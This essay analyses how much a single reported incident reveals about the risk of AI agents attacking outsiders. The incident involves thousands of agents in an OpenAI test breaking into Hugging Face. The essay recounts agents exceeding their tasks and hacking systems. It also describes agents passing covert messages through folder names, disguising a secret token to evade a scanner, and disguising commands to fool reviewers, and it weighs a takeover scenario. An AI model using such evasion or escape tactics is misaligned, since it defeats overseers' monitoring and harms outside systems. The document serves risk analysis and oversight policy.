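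James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz considered organisations that can't wait for more cases, because the next one might be a disaster. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), they suggested examining a single event in much greater detail and from several points of view. They also suggested studying events that nearly happened, hence the "or fewer", but recognised that these are ambiguous. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, an airline can conclude that collisions are a real danger or that its pilots are good at avoiding them.

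### Most-likely and least-likely cases

The political scientist Harry Eckstein proposed in 1975 that some cases test a theory much more severely than others. A theory is badly damaged if it fails in a most-likely case, where it ought to hold if it holds anywhere. It gains strong support if it succeeds in a least-likely case, where conditions are very unfavourable to it. Jack Levy, also a political scientist, called reasoning from a least-likely case the "Sinatra inference", after the song lyric that anyone who can make it in New York can make it anywhere.

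Flyvbjerg describes a well-known most-likely case. In the 1960s, John Goldthorpe and colleagues tested the idea that well-paid British workers were losing their separate class identity. They chose Luton, a prosperous industrial town with high wages and stable employment, because it was as favourable to the idea as anywhere they could find. Even there, they found a distinct working-class culture, so the idea was probably wrong about less prosperous towns too.

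The same reasoning applies to a safety failure. Suppose we want to know whether agents sometimes attack outsiders in ordinary use or only in extreme conditions. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Observation | Probability if agents sometimes attack in ordinary use | Probability if they attack only in extreme conditions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in a test whose conditions favour it | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
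| No attack in such a test | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Attack with every safeguard on and an easy task | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
| No attack with every safeguard on and an easy task | 95% | 99.9% | 0.95 |

An attack in conditions that favour it is weak evidence about ordinary use, because we would expect it whether or not the system is normally safe. Good behaviour in the same test would have been more informative. An attack with every safeguard on would be by far the most informative result, even if it did little damage and few people reported it.

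Some of OpenAI's less famous incidents are better evidence about ordinary use than the break-in at Hugging Face, because they involved tasks much closer to ordinary office work than ExploitGym is. According to OpenAI, an agent in training on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on several Google Drive links it could not open. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, but it tried to use Artifactory to get onto the internet, and failed. The agent that entered the Australian health portal in June was only looking up spending on medicines. To judge what these incidents show about ordinary use, we would also need to know which safeguards were on.

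There are good objections to relying heavily on such labels. Steffen Hertog calls the older grounds for choosing cases "relatively hazy", since they depend on a researcher's judgement of what was likely. After an incident, hindsight can bias that judgement, and a company has an obvious reason to describe the conditions as extreme. Coppedge (2007), responding to Gerring's work, argued that political science has no truly crucial cases, because political events have many causes, none of which guarantees the result. The same is true of AI agents' actions. The labels are still useful if an analyst uses them to adjust the weight of the evidence, as in the table, rather than to treat one case as decisive.

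The labels are also less useful for studying mechanisms. Ingo Rohlfing reports that Derek Beach and Rasmus Pedersen argue it makes no sense to combine them with tracing causes step by step. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents communicated through folder names in a software store, and the records of this are equally good evidence whether the attack was likely or unlikely.

### How the July test differed from ordinary use

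The Hugging Face incident was close to a most-likely case for an attack, but some test conditions made an attack harder. The table compares the test conditions with ordinary use, meaning a business or private customer running a released model with its normal safeguards.

| Condition in the July test | Ordinary use | Probable effect on risk in ordinary use | Confidence in the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
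| An unreleased model supplied about 95% of the agents | Released models | Lower | Medium |
| Filters against hacking were off | Filters are normally on | Lower | High |
| An estimated 30% to 40% of tasks were impossible | Some tasks are impossible, but probably far fewer | Lower | Medium to high |
| Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, some for days | Most runs are probably shorter, and customers' agents are mostly separate | Lower per run, unclear in total | Low |
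| Agents had no direct internet access | Agents often have internet access and a customer's passwords | Higher | Medium |

The unreleased research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Customers could not use it, but its behaviour may not be unique. OpenAI found that agents had learned to improvise communication channels during the training of several of its models. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to investigate whether the research model might have influenced later products indirectly, for example by generating their training data.

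The filters are the clearest difference, at least for hacking. But they work only when people use a model through a company that applies them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. In July, Epoch AI cited estimates that one such model, GLM 5.2, had a hacking ability between those of two Anthropic models released four to seven months before it. Epoch AI thought the latest closed models had pulled further ahead, so it could not predict when open models would catch up.

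The effect of impossible tasks can be roughly calculated from OpenAI's figures. The 198 tasks that none of its models had solved made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = about 47

Suppose that only 1% of tasks in ordinary use are hopeless, compared with 22% in the test, and that nothing else differs. The average risk, measured against a solvable task, would be:

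In the test: 0.22 × 47 + 0.78 × 1 = about 11.1

In ordinary use: 0.01 × 47 + 0.99 × 1 = about 1.5

The risk would be about eight times lower in ordinary use, but only about three times lower if 5% of ordinary tasks were hopeless. Nobody has published the real share of hopeless tasks, but broken links, missing files and expired passwords are common in office work. The factor of 47 also mixes impossible tasks with very hard ones, and joining a message board differs from attacking a company.

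Scale is the most difficult condition to judge. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason, and it let some reason for far longer than its products allow. A customer's agent usually has less time and encounters fewer strangers. But customers together run many agents, so a lower risk per run could still produce more incidents. The limits on how long agents may work are also likely to rise.

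The lack of direct internet access, however, made the test less dangerous. The July agents had to break out of their environment before they could do any harm outside it, while an agent that already has a customer's email account and cloud passwords can cause damage without breaking out. An analyst who lists only the conditions that made the test more dangerous will underestimate the risk elsewhere.

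### The part played by a released model

About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident cannot be blamed entirely on an experimental model. According to OpenAI, one Sol agent reproduced another agent's exploit and ran its own code on a Hugging Face server. It obtained temporary credentials, but the system blocked its attempts to read more widely. Another Sol agent copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one. A third used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows.

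These actions show that the unreleased model is not the only one that would do such things. They are much weaker evidence of how Sol behaves when customers use it, with its filters on and no attack already under way.

### Testing OpenAI's claim about its guardrails

OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails in its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". Most of the reassurance customers can take from the company's account depends on this claim. OpenAI offers three pieces of evidence for it, none from an outside test.

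One is that its filters flagged high-risk responses from ExploitGym as unsafe. This is easy to believe, because the same kind of filters hindered Wijk and colleagues when they began using Sol to analyse the transcripts, until OpenAI gave them a version without filters. But the assignment in ExploitGym is openly to hack software, so a filter that recognises hacking would flag the assignment itself. It might be much worse at catching an agent that starts on a spreadsheet and turns to hacking halfway through.

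OpenAI also built a new test of how readily agents compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, running agents with the instructions and control software from OpenAI's products could reduce the rate of compromise to less than 1% of its usual level. The report attributes this result to the ChatGPT software in one passage and to Codex, the company's coding agent, in another, and it doesn't name the model tested. OpenAI had stopped all use of the internal research model by 25 July, so the result may well be about a different model.

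What even a hundredfold reduction achieves depends on the starting rate and the number of agents. If 700 of 20,000 agents would otherwise have attacked, the reduction would leave 7. One of those might be enough to bring in others if the agents shared a message board. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was as low as 7 in 20,000 would take roughly 8,600 runs without a failure, and OpenAI has not published how many it ran.

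The remaining evidence concerns auto-review, a Codex feature that uses another model to check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. If, for illustration, it had an independent 90% chance of catching each dangerous action, an agent that took ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one past the reviewer, but only a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting all ten past. The protection is therefore strong if the first flag stops the run, but much weaker if a flag blocks only that action and the agent can try again.

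Old transcripts also can't show how agents would have reacted to the reviewer. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents often thought about how to get past automated checks. When a scanner at Hugging Face rejected files that contained a secret token, one agent planned to disguise the token. Agents had also learned to make a harmless-looking command run a different one. This might deceive a reviewer that reads commands, although the reviewer would have had a chance to notice the agents setting up the trick. OpenAI maintains that no such tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs that the outside investigators found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

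Detecting an attack also doesn't guarantee that it will be stopped. A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. Customers might not use auto-review, since OpenAI recommends it but the report doesn't describe it as compulsory.

The claim is probably true of the July attack, because the filters would have interrupted a hacking test almost immediately. There is far too little evidence to extend it to agents that overstep their limits during ordinary work. A better test would give live agents ordinary tasks they can't complete, with every product safeguard on, and let outsiders publish the number of runs and failures.

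### Two arguments for acting on one event

Some people think the incident justifies strong precautions without waiting for such tests. In her Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra called it a major warning that might be the last. She compared it with the typical published cases of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. To her, the incident felt more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover.

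Cotra expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Those copies could interfere with monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the agents could come to control how it built future systems. If governments and armies also depended on those systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents that did try to hide from people might leave no clear warning, and a company might also cover up the problem.

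The six-month comparison is weaker evidence of a trend than it appears. The earlier cases came from different tests, mostly of single agents, so some of the apparent jump may come from launching tens of thousands of agents with access to the same software store. But OpenAI also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run, which is separate evidence of a trend. Cotra's prediction about hidden copies is specific enough to check, but her prediction that later warnings may be less clear is harder to test, because a year without clear warnings could mean that agents behaved well or that they successfully hid their misbehaviour.

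In July, Helen Toner, who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, made a different case in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026). She wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and still did not know how to prevent one. American policy concentrated on testing models before their release and paid little attention to how companies used unreleased models internally. No rule had required OpenAI to tell anyone about the attack.

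Saying that an event is "a matter of time" is a weak prediction unless it includes a timeframe. An event with a 1% chance each month is more likely than not to happen within 69 months, and one with a 20% chance each month within four months. Both are a matter of time, but they call for very different levels of urgency.

Toner's point about internal use is stronger. An unreleased model, missing safeguards and a huge number of parallel agents are unusual for a customer but much less so inside a company that trains and tests such models. For a regulator concerned with internal use, the incident is therefore direct evidence about the relevant systems. The public also knew nothing about the three break-ins until Anthropic disclosed them two days after her article.

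She proposed starting with the safety tests that companies already run before releasing a model, and repeating them regularly, perhaps every quarter, on their best internal models. Later measures could include government examiners based inside AI companies, as in large banks, and compulsory incident reports.

### Deciding without knowing the rate

It can be sensible to take a precaution without a good estimate of the risk. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10,000. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1 in 10,000, so nobody has to decide whether the true figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. More generally, a precaution is worth its cost when:

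probability of the loss × share of the risk it removes × size of the loss > cost

If the same precaution removed only a tenth of the risk, the probability would have to be above 1 in 1,000.

This is the best reply to someone who wants to wait for a failure rate. Waiting is also risky, because each new incident that would improve the estimate might itself be a disaster. If the loss would be permanent, such as the loss of human control that Cotra fears, there may be no chance to use the better estimate.

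Critics can answer that the calculation still needs a probability, even if only a rough one, and that it can justify almost anything. If the imagined loss is 10 billion instead of 10,000, the precaution becomes worth taking at a probability of 1 in 10 billion, which nobody can distinguish from zero. Somebody who guarded against 10,000 different dangers at a cost of 1 each would spend 10,000, as much as the original loss. The rule can even support opposite policies. Banning tests without safeguards might prevent an escape, while requiring such tests might reveal a dangerous ability in time, and choosing between the two policies requires estimates of both probabilities.

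In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) studied the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. They proved that no method can learn this probability to within a given percentage of its true value without some assumption about how common the rarer kinds are. That precision matters because 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, yet a precaution can be worth its cost at the higher probability and not at the lower.

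A reasonable compromise is to find out which decisions depend on the estimate. Suppose an optimist puts the yearly chance of a serious attack at 1 in 100,000 and a pessimist puts it at 1 in 100. The table assumes each precaution would remove the whole risk for a year.

| Cost of the precaution, for a loss of 1,000,000 | Worth taking if the chance is above | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
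| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Take it | Take it |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Don't | Take it |
| 20,000 | 1 in 50 | Don't | Don't |

The optimist and the pessimist only need to settle their disagreement about the precaution that costs 100. Repeating existing safety tests on internal models might be cheap enough for both to accept. Stopping all tests without safeguards would be a much bigger sacrifice, partly because companies would learn less about what their models can do.

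One incident can also show where an easy precaution would help, which can change a decision even if nobody's estimate of the risk changes. Before July, a company that wanted to keep its agents apart had to think of every piece of software they shared, but now it knows to check the package store. OpenAI cut off its research agents' access to Artifactory on 20 July and later removed Artifactory from that environment. But the July agents had also passed files to one another through Hugging Face datasets and an outside service, so securing only the package store would leave other routes open.
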